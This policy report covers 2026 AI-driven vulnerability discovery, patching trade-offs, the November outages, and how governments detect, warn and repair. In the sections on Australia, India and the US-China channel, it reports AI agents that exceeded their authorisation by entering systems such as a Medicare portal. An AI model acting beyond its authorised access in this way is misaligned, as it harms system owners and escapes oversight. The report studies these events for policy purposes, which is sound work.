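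Ranking patches by urgency helps more than another modest increase in capacity would. If one patch in ten is urgent, eight urgent patches arrive each month, and the team can test them all and still have room for 12 others. The backlog grows just as fast, but it contains only the less urgent patches. If the team misjudges one urgent patch in ten, though, about ten dangerous flaws will be waiting in the backlog after a year.

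Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he hopes the discovery of flaws will peak and then decline as developers fix the underlying problems. In the example, if after a year the number of new patches fell back to eight a month, the team would clear only 12 old patches a month and would need five years to catch up.

Real teams have some advantages over this one. A single update from Microsoft can fix hundreds of flaws, so ten times as many flaws may not require ten times as many updates. A newer update often includes the older ones, which shortens the queue. But a larger update changes more of the system, and if it causes a fault, the team may have to remove all of it and reopen every flaw it fixed.

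### The outages of November 2026

From 12 to 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several large banks, the NSA's classified internal network and Apple's online services. Officials denied that anyone was attacking the country. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the failures were connected, but he also said patching could cause "short-term disruption". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, blamed the pressure to patch many AI-discovered flaws at once.

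Rubio and Warner can both be right, because the failures could have had separate technical causes even if the same pressure to patch quickly made several of them more likely. But each case needs its own evidence of that pressure, and the organisations mostly don't mention it in their explanations. The table shows the public evidence as of 19 November.

| Organisation | Its own explanation | Evidence for a link to patching | How well established |
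|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and airlines | Excess data from routers; a contractor was replacing copper wiring with fibre | Only officials' general remarks | Maintenance reported, link to patching not established |
| Banks | JPMorgan Chase: a "software bug in on-premises hardware", not cyber-related | Senator Warner's office; unnamed sources on talks with Congress | Plausible, not established |
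| Microsoft | A defect in a July update, exposed by a later network change | The company's own account of the update | Faulty update established, rushed security patch not |
| NSA | "Temporary degradation" during routine maintenance | The Director of National Intelligence, on the record | Established |

The clearest case of such a repair is at the NSA. According to Mother Jones, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox Business that the agency had been installing patches for a vulnerability announced in October, which people had found with a lot of help from AI. Installing patches is a form of maintenance, so his account fits the agency's own description. It doesn't show whether the NSA had tested the patches properly.

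The air traffic failure stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 9,100 flights that Friday. The FAA said it had initially traced the failure to "excessive data flooding the systems" from routers in Texas and Arkansas, but it had not announced the underlying cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had blamed the contractor's wiring work. That work could have caused the flood of data, but neither explanation involves a software patch. United Airlines had a separate failure several days later, and IBTimes UK gives no cause for it.

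Microsoft's outage lasted nearly 24 hours. The company traced it to a bug introduced by a July update to its network gateway servers, and said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". Part of the fault lay in software that had been running for about four months, so the outage is a poor example of a patch rushed out in November, though more testing in the summer might have caught the bug.

The evidence on the banks is harder to judge. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches had contributed to both the NSA and the banking outages. The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private talks, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Stanciuc wrote that The Next Web had not verified that report, and the two accounts may rest on the same conversations. JPMorgan's explanation doesn't rule out a patch, since patches can introduce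 software bugs, but the bank has not publicly blamed one. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages, and the causes may differ between banks.

Apple blamed its outage on a faulty internal update but did not call the update a security fix. Of these failures, only the NSA's has a public, named source linking it to a flaw that AI helped find. Clayton told a House committee that there was so far no indication the outages were related.

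### Patching now or testing first

Installing an untested patch removes one risk but creates another. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company A Security sells automated security testing, told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Amit Shah, head of the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch may see only a recommendation and not the systems it affects. Steinhauer thinks some disruption is unavoidable and compares it to closing a cracked bridge, which is better than letting it collapse.

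An organisation can use rough numbers to compare the risk of installing a patch untested with the risk of waiting to test it. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping a bank's payments, which would cost $10 million, and a week of testing cuts that chance to 0.5%. Testing then reduces the expected loss by $150,000 (1.5% of $10 million). If a break-in would cost $50 million, waiting is the worse choice only if the chance of a break-in during that week is above 0.3%. The chance is probably lower than that for an obscure flaw on an internal server, and probably much higher for a flaw on a public website if a demonstration is already circulating.

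CISA's main directive on patching follows similar reasoning. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, came out on 10 June, eight days after the executive order. It sets the deadline for a repair according to four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Does the flaw appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
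- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

The shortest repair deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, but agencies can defer low-risk repairs, which frees staff to test urgent patches. In certain cases, agencies must also check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch, since a patch does not remove an intruder.

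Moussouris objects that two or three of these criteria depend on the organisation, so no central office can set one order of repair that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. CISA publishes its own answers to the last three questions for every CVE, but leaves each agency to work out which systems are exposed. Its answers can cover the software but not what the owner uses it for. An attacker with total control of a server that hospital wards rely on could endanger patients, whereas total control of a lobby screen would be a nuisance.

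The directive binds only civilian federal agencies and exempts national security systems. It therefore did not set a deadline for the NSA's classified network or for any bank or airline, although CISA encourages everyone to follow it. CISA's (2026) summary of the directive's key actions does not include testing patches before installation. Agencies have to fit any testing into the time allowed. For a three-day deadline, that may mean trying the patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to reverse it.

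Under its disclosure process, CISA may, where possible, arrange with a software maker for users to get, test and install a fix before anyone publishes the flaw. This works best when few people need the fix, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw behind it, and AI makes that faster. When there is no time for this, an organisation can disconnect the vulnerable system while it tests. During the PHP emergency in October, CISA told organisations to install the fixes or take their systems offline. A ministry can close a website for a day with little disruption, but a bank that disconnects its payment system causes the same outage as a bad patch would have.

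## How do other governments organise detection and response?

The Bank of England warned about hurried patching four months before the outages of November 2026. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, judged on 26 June that patching "could itself become a source of systemic operational risk". According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), even a fairly mild scenario would require firms to find and fix flaws much faster, which would cause more errors and disruption. The outages mostly hit American organisations, so they don't show whether British banks acted on the warning.

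### The United Kingdom

Britain divides the work among several public bodies. UK AISI, part of the science ministry, tests new models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supplies threat intelligence and technical advice. The Treasury is the lead department for the financial sector's resilience, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise financial firms.

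UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, and its findings had reached a minister within a week of the model's announcement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said researchers had found it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. He said it had completed a cyber range in full, which a listener could have taken to mean that it could defeat almost any defence. He later clarified that the range simulated a corporate network. Narayan also said that officials had "taken action", but he gave no details in the remarks City AM quotes.

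The findings reached the banks mainly through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together financial firms, the authorities and the NCSC. The Bank and UK Finance, the industry's trade body, chair it jointly. CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group* reports that on 22 April, 15 days after Anthropic's announcement, the two chairs said the industry "is prepared for these developments". In the United States, Bessent and Powell had met bank chiefs on the day of Anthropic's announcement.

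CMORG met again in May with UK AISI present, so firms could hear from the people who had tested the models. It then ran a webinar on reducing the risk, and in June it issued guidance that the NCSC helped write. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, describes these steps in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), his reply to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the Treasury.

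The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They told firms that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner can do, at greater speed and lower cost. In the text the FCA published, the authorities ask boards to understand the risk and to take account of old systems that no longer get security updates. They want firms to fix large numbers of flaws, keep track of the outside software they use, including open-source code, and recover quickly from disruption.

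The statement introduces no new expectations, according to a note at its end. This helped the authorities publish it 18 days before Trump signed his executive order, since new rules would normally have needed a consultation. But a bank that believed it met the existing rules could have concluded that it had nothing to change.

By July the authorities sounded less confident than CMORG's chairs had in April. The Financial Policy Committee saw a "significant increase" in the risks to financial stability. Bailey wrote that the Bank was considering whether firms' ability to recover was still adequate. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls a system from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that keeps a minimum service running while the main system is down. Both are preparations for attacks that succeed. CMORG's April statement now looks premature,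 although it may have helped keep customers calm.

When MPs asked Bailey which part of the system was in the lead, he replied that cyber resilience in finance is "inherently a shared responsibility" and named the Treasury as lead department in a footnote. Sharing responsibility seems to have worked tolerably for advice, because the same bodies meet regularly in CMORG. It is less suited to an emergency that also affects energy and telecoms, which Bailey pointed out the banks depend on. In such an emergency, ministers can meet as COBR, the Cabinet Office's emergency committee. Neither Bailey's letter nor the joint statement mentions a test result that would oblige UK AISI to alert the NCSC or ministers, so how a test result leads to a decision seems to depend on officials' judgement.

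### What Britain cannot compel

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the goodwill of American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have often given it access, but that can change from one version to the next. In September it did not have access to Mythos 5.1, the newest version of Anthropic's restricted model, according to an unnamed person cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The US government can also block access, as it did in June when it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

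Raconteur's *UK Regulators and Banks to Hold Urgent Meeting* reports that the UK government was considering standardised tests for the AI models that British banks use. The Bank of England had warned the government that voluntary monitoring was neither frequent nor systematic enough. Such tests would show whether a bank's own AI is safe to use, but would reveal little about an attacker's model.

Regulators can order a bank to strengthen its defences, but the bank may depend on a cloud company they have no power over. Parliament tried to close this gap in 2023 with the Critical Third Parties regime. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the financial regulators can set rules for its services to the sector and demand information from it. In April 2026 the Treasury still would not commit to bringing major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year. The parliamentary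 committee criticised this delay, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In July, Bailey expected designations within days. The power therefore went unused while the authorities were asking banks to check their suppliers.

Other measures were still plans. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, called on AI companies to help build a "national cyber shield". Bailey hoped that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen other critical sectors. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would extend cyber regulation to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. The government has the most control over repairs to its own systems, as it showed when it took services offline during the PHP emergency.

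### The European Union's powers over developers

The EU has much stronger powers over developers than Britain does. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The Act allows it to:

- demand documents and other information from the developer;
- evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access through a software interface or to the source code;
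- require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Office could then act on a jump in capability that the developer had missed or played down.

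These powers are better suited to models already on sale in Europe than to early detection. Most of the duties apply once a company places a model on the EU market, so a model still in an American laboratory may not be covered. The Office can evaluate a model only if it has found the developer's information insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. UK AISI can start sooner, but only if the developer agrees.

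### Five months to reach Mythos

The EU eventually negotiated access to a Mythos model, which Anthropic offered to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which relays the Financial Times, Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco for talks, and one open question was how much access Anthropic might get to European systems while ENISA used the model. At that point, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States known to have access.

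The American restrictions in June complicated the talks further. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) also reported. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

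The Commission's enforcement powers had applied for 39 days by then. In the statement Business Standard quotes, its spokesperson credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentioned no formal demand. The prospect of enforcement may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but it was probably not the main reason, because Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began.

The delay reduced defenders' head start. ENISA got access about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. UK AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview could have appeared between early August and early November. On that estimate, attackers could have had a comparable tool at about the time the EU's agency began testing. ENISA still gained some lead because the model it got was newer than Mythos Preview.

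### Who warns and repairs in Europe

ENISA can test, advise and coordinate, but it cannot order a hospital to patch its systems. Member states do most of the operational work. Each has at least one computer security incident response team, and the teams share information through a network whose secretariat ENISA provides. Under the NIS2 directive, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours.

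A newer law, the Cyber Resilience Act, places duties on companies that make software and connected devices. Its reporting rules were due to start on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn a national response team and ENISA. This is useful because usually only the maker can write the patch. The reporting duty doesn't cover flaws that a model has found but nobody has exploited, and these make up most of the 2026 surge. The Act's wider duties to fix flaws start in December 2027.

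The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and can require them to correct weaknesses. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major technology incidents and lets European authorities oversee critical technology suppliers. The act began to apply in January 2025, while Britain was still preparing to designate its first critical suppliers.

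The European Systemic Risk Board looks for dangers to the EU's whole financial system. It can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot give orders. In July 2026, it published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*. The paper's policy options apply to frontier models in general, so that a new release from Anthropic would not make them outdated. The board acknowledged that data on real-world use were limited, but found that the available evidence consistently showed models could find many flaws, a significant share of them severe.

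### Australia and India

Neither Australia nor India has a leading frontier developer, and both have learned from companies abroad that AI agents had entered systems on their territory. Their laws rely heavily on reports from victims.

Since 2019, Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), has required banks and insurers to report material security incidents within 72 hours under its standard CPS 234. They must also tell APRA within ten business days of discovering a material weakness in their defences that they do not expect to fix in time. An Australian bank that learned a new model could break its payment software, and had no prompt remedy, would probably have to report this before any attack, whereas a US bank would not.

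The rule works only if the bank recognises the weakness. A bank without access to the model may not know that its software has become easier to attack. A cautious bank might also report too many weaknesses, which would leave APRA with the same sorting problem that software maintainers face.

For critical infrastructure more broadly, Australian ministers can authorise orders to an operator when a serious cyber incident is under way or imminent. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate can intervene in the operator's systems. Laws passed in 2024 also limit how regulators can use information that a company shares with the directorate or the national cyber coordinator during an incident. This reduces companies' fear that asking for help will lead to a penalty. American banks may have the same fear about Treasury.

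None of these arrangements detected the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal. The government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI and later made it public. Officials might have noticed sooner if the agent had damaged the portal, but an intruder that only reads data leaves fewer signs.

India's rules set a shorter deadline and apply to most organisations. Since 2022 its computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required companies and public bodies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. It can also order them to take action or hand over information while it responds to an incident. In 2026 CERT-In used what it saw across many victims to publish warnings, including the one about faster attacks on financial firms, a pattern a single bank could not easily have seen.

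A six-hour reporting deadline doesn't help if the victim fails to notice the intrusion, as happened in the Indian cases where AI agents had exceeded their authorisation. The same rules also require organisations to keep their system logs for 180 days, which is more helpful in such cases. If a developer discloses an intrusion 84 days later, as OpenAI did in Australia, a victim that has kept its logs can still work out what the agent did.

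### How to prepare without the model

The US government or an American AI company can cut off foreign access to American models with a single decision. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls this "sovereign access risk". A government can reduce the harm in advance because many defences are the same whichever model the attacker uses. The paper finds that financial authorities are mostly reinforcing existing rules on patching, governance and recovery, and see little need for separate AI rules.

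A ministry could take several steps that don't require a frontier model. It could start by listing its systems and noting which ones face the internet and which no longer receive updates. It could then restrict staff accounts, so that one stolen password gives access to fewer systems, and practise restoring its most important services from clean backups. It should also decide in advance who may disconnect a service at night or over a weekend.

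For early warning, officials can read the results that UK AISI and others publish. They can also run the best open models on their own code and networks. These models are some months behind the frontier but good enough to find many ordinary mistakes, and UK AISI's cheap search of its own platform suggests that such searches need not be expensive.

Access to the newest models still makes a difference. Companies that have them will probably scan widely used software, and every country benefits from the patches, but nobody abroad will scan a tax system that one ministry wrote for itself. The government that owns it has to find the flaws with weaker tools or persuade an AI developer to grant access. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), also from the BIS, likewise says that the medium-term risk to the financial system depends partly on who can get the best tools and the computing power to run them. It adds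 that the costs may favour attackers. A government that gains access therefore also needs money to use it.

### Testing institutes and financial bodies

Governments could share tests instead of each seeking its own access. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Australia, set up a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Members have run joint exercises, including one in 2025 with cyber tasks for AI agents. That exercise focused on questions of testing method, such as how small changes in the set-up affect a result, and was not meant to rank models.

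Common methods help countries interpret one another's scores, but the network cannot require a member to share a confidential finding, and a developer's agreement with one institute may forbid sharing it. UK AISI and CAISI provided a more practical example of cooperation when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model. They did so outside the network's joint exercises.

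In finance, the G7 Cyber Expert Group advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies. The Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair the group, which gives them a regular channel for comparing warnings. In the autumn before Mythos Preview, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity, encouraging governments to monitor developments and work with companies and universities. In July, Bailey wrote that the group planned to "accelerate significantly" and expand its work on AI over the coming months.

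By then the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, had published a draft proposing twelve sound practices for adopting AI. One covers cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier models. The draft mostly concerns how financial firms should manage AI, and the board cannot force a country to follow it. In May the International Monetary Fund had warned that AI cyberattacks could set off a financial crisis, according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. These bodies have helped regulators describe the danger in similar terms. Their published work contains guidance and warnings, but no arrangement for alerting members within hours of a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

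### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the US text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither version of the sentence that creates the channel defines an incident or names the office that will answer a call.

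The two governments need a channel because, if an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either side would assure the other in such a case. A message explaining what the agent was doing, and that the company had stopped it, might prevent retaliation. But China might not believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack could send the same one.

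Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The United States has no general federal requirement for AI companies to report such incidents. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have alerted Beijing until OpenAI found out.

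Experts disagree about what the threshold should be. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls and reveal fewer secrets. Triolo's would give a warning while the victim could still limit the damage, but companies and governments would have to admit to many more embarrassing failures.

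Over the following two months, the two countries made further promises, but there were no public reports of them using the channel. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the countries planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. China's account of the 19 November meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

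Bessent described one understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi Jinping about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's includes the military commitment. That commitment concerns how governments use AI in war and would not help them report an accident at a company.

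Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so each side has reason to hide what its models can do. An incident channel requires less disclosure, since a government can report what an AI agent did without explaining how the model works.

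### The arrangements compared

The table covers the public record up to early December 2026. "Repair" means the strongest power available to get a weakness removed or contained.

| Arrangement | Notice and verify | Decide | Warn | Repair | Documented action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI tests, with developers' consent | Shared; Treasury leads for finance | NCSC, regulators, CMORG | Orders to supervised financial firms | Tests of Mythos Preview; joint statement in May; CMORG guidance in June |
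| European Union | AI Office can demand information and evaluations; ENISA tests by agreement | Commission for models, member states for most incidents | ENISA and national response teams | Recall of a model; orders to supervised banks | ENISA tests of Mythos 5 and Astra; risk board's report in July |
| Australia | Reports from victims; banks also report serious weaknesses | Ministers and regulators | Signals directorate, APRA | Orders to infrastructure operators; direct intervention as a last resort | Public disclosure of the Medicare intrusion |
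| India | Reports within six hours of noticing | CERT-In for incident response | CERT-In | Orders during an incident | Findings on AI-assisted attacks and stray agents |
| Network of testing institutes | Joint work on test methods | No power | No alert duty | None | Joint exercises, including cyber tasks in 2025 |
| G7 group and Financial Stability Board | Members share assessments | No binding power | Statements and guidance | None | G7 statement in 2025; draft practices in June 2026 |
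| US-China channel | Depends on each side's own reporting | Each government decides what to send | Direct messages between governments | None | Agreement in September; no reported use |

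## Why is a fast response hard?

Britain's financial authorities issued joint advice 38 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The United States launched its Gold Eagle clearinghouse 98 days after the announcement, though setting up a clearinghouse takes longer than writing a statement. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had watched a demonstration in which the model found a flaw in a bank's systems and emptied accounts. He blamed part of the problem on Congress, calling it "very slow moving" and "usually reactive".

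### What a delay costs

Capability here means UK AISI's time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model can usually complete. If capability doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*D*) during a delay of *d* days. The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 8 months and 4.7 months, and adds 3 months as a rough fast case because AISI's later tests suggest a steeper trend.

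The longest delay in the table is two to three years, which is how long Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said it takes to develop a regulation (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

| Delay | Growth if *D* is 8 months | Growth if *D* is 4.7 months | Growth if *D* is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the longest early access under the executive order | 1.09 times | 1.16 times | 1.26 times |
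| 98 days, from the Mythos announcement to Gold Eagle | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Two years, a fairly quick regulation | 8 times | 34 times | 256 times |

At the middle rate, if the best model on 7 April could complete tasks that take two hours, the best model on 14 July could complete ones that take about 3.2 hours.

These figures are only illustrative. Developers release models at intervals, so capabilities may not advance during a 30-day delay, or they may jump. A longer time horizon also does not make a model proportionally more dangerous. Moving from two-hour to four-hour tasks may change nothing for a company that an attacker could already break into in one hour, but it could determine whether an attack on a better-defended company succeeds. The two-year row extends a trend far beyond the period over which anyone has measured it.

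The formula also leaves out what people do during the delay. A review before release keeps the new model away from most attackers in the meantime. Defenders also didn't wait for Gold Eagle, since Anthropic's partners were already using the model to find flaws. A month's delay therefore does little harm if defenders have the model during that month, and much more if attackers have an equivalent one and defenders don't.

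### Staff and money

CISA has roughly 1,000 fewer staff than it had in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Mother Jones reports a loss of over 1,000 and says that in the spring the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million. Congress will make the final decision, and CISA's current funding runs out in December. At a House hearing in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did not directly answer a member who asked whether the staff cuts had been a mistake.

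Some of the criticism comes from the president's own party. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber policy, said the administration had "weakened CISA" and that Congress should instead expand the agency's capabilities. His Democratic colleague James Walkinshaw said local governments and infrastructure operators that cannot defend themselves against hostile states depend on CISA for help.

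The agency has also gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader (The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the data company Palantir, avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at his hearing on 19 November (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). One senator from each party then placed a hold on his nomination because of his remarks about the 2020 election and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. An acting director can still issue directives but has less standing to argue with the budget office or make lasting promises to companies.

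People who understand both AI and cyber defence are particularly scarce in government. They need to judge whether a model's test score is impressive and know what it means for an old payment system. One of the bills in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would have CISA pilot a scheme to borrow AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. The government also competes for these people with the companies it is trying to assess. Thomas Lind, a policy adviser to Sean Cairncross at ONCD, left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

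Sometimes one official has to do several jobs. At the Federal Aviation Administration, the same person is acting chief AI officer, acting chief information officer and acting head of the information and technology division. Senator Tammy Duckworth objected to "one person doing three jobs" during a complex modernisation, according to FedScoop's *Duffy teases changes to tech leadership at Transportation Department*.

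In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, urges agencies to get the "basic blocking and tackling" right, because neglecting the fundamentals makes an attacker's job much easier. Agencies can do some of that with the staff and tools they have. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Congress that there is too much data for people alone to follow, and that security teams should use AI to detect and contain intruders. If he is right, replacing every employee CISA has lost would not by itself make the agency fast enough. But somebody has to install and supervise those tools, and restoring the budget would not immediately bring back the experienced people who have left.

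### Findings that operators cannot see

Classifying the benchmark for covered models protects the government's test methods, but it can also prevent the people who run exposed systems from seeing useful findings.

An engineer at a water utility needs only the conclusion of a test, for example that new models can break into a certain kind of remote-access system within hours. If that conclusion is classified along with the test, she cannot read it without a security clearance and an approved place to read it. Officials can write an unclassified version, but deciding what is safe to include and getting it approved take time.

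Two days after Trump signed the executive order, Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, said at a hearing that a "central oversight question" would be how CISA turns early access to models into practical guidance for operators (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

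Operators could act on the 2 December cryptography warning even though some details were withheld. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Do not ignore this. This is no longer a drill*, Cloudflare's Matthew Prince wrote, "we can't give you all the details yet". Guidance without full details would be less useful to a hospital that had to choose which of its systems to disconnect that night.

Information also reaches the government slowly and in pieces. A Homeland Security council counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, according to testimony by the electric companies' trade association, EEI (2025). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says eight of them apply to the financial sector. A company that has an incident may therefore have to report it to several agencies, and no single agency receives all the reports.

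Congress tried to fix this in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which would have operators report incidents to CISA. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, warned in December that unless the law was implemented, incidents might be reported only in "some soda straw way", White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

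But a broad duty to report could bring CISA more reports than it can handle. One electric company estimated that it alone might file 65,000 reports by 2033 under the proposed rule, almost a third of the total CISA expected. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric companies, has an interest in lighter duties, so the estimate may be high. Separate reports to different agencies also have some use, because a bank regulator wants to know whether payments are still working and the FBI wants evidence about the attackers.

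Officials can lack the facts even when they know about an incident. Nineteen days after the air traffic failure began on November 13, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the contractor L3Harris had still not handed over its logs. Within the government, Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, has said that agencies can no longer respond to large incidents by exchanging emails, phone calls and PDF files. In FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, 'empower CISOs'*, he describes an exercise for more than 60 cyber staff from civilian agencies and calls it a first for the government.

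### Offices with conflicting aims

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to keep the country's lead in AI and protect Americans' interests. A warning about a new model may help protect those interests but hurt the country's lead if it frightens customers or delays a release. Hindustan Times reports that Cairncross clashed with colleagues and industry officials over how to increase oversight of leading models without creating burdensome rules.

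Members of Congress face the same choice. At a House hearing on communications networks on 22 July, the witness Lindsay Gorman, a former White House technology adviser, warned of both the cyber risks that AI creates and the loss of American leadership to China (*AI, Cybersecurity, And The Expanding Threat Landscape*). Garbarino thinks reducing cyber risk and keeping the American lead are compatible aims. He opposes slowing AI down but supports testing and guardrails. A serious attack carried out with an American model would presumably hurt the industry too. But the two aims conflict when officials have to decide within a day or two whether to hold back a particular product.

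Intelligence and defence also have conflicting goals. Offensive cyber operations once needed long discussions between agencies and approval from senior officials. In January, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that this changed in 2018, when a presidential memorandum allowed the president to delegate more of these decisions, mainly to US Cyber Command. The witness saw operational benefits but said the change had reopened questions about oversight and about intelligence interests, such as the value of quietly watching a network that an operation would disrupt.

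Delegation could therefore let the government attack a foreign network faster than its defensive agencies can agree on a warning about a new model. Slow decisions are also partly a choice, since a president can assign them to one organisation in advance. This would be harder for defence, because most of the exposed networks belong to companies that the president does not command. An agency with both offensive and defensive roles does not always favour secrecy, since the NSA warned the public about the cryptographic weaknesses.

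Bank supervisors also have a conflict, because they work with banks on cyber vulnerabilities but can penalise a bank for the weaknesses it admits. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed works "very closely" with financial firms to understand how they use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

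Examiners can find known weaknesses without the bank's help, but the Fed depends on banks to report the ones a new AI model reveals, because examiners don't yet know those exist.

### Cairncross's departure

The national cyber director can give few orders, so the job depends heavily on the president's confidence. The director, Sean Cairncross, evidently lost that confidence. On 20 November, a day after news broke that Cairncross was leaving, Trump told reporters "I didn't think he was good enough", according to The National's *Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'* (2026).

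Other accounts of his exit differ:

- Unnamed White House officials said that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, wanted him out because he "lacked the strong cyber credentials" for the job (IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*).
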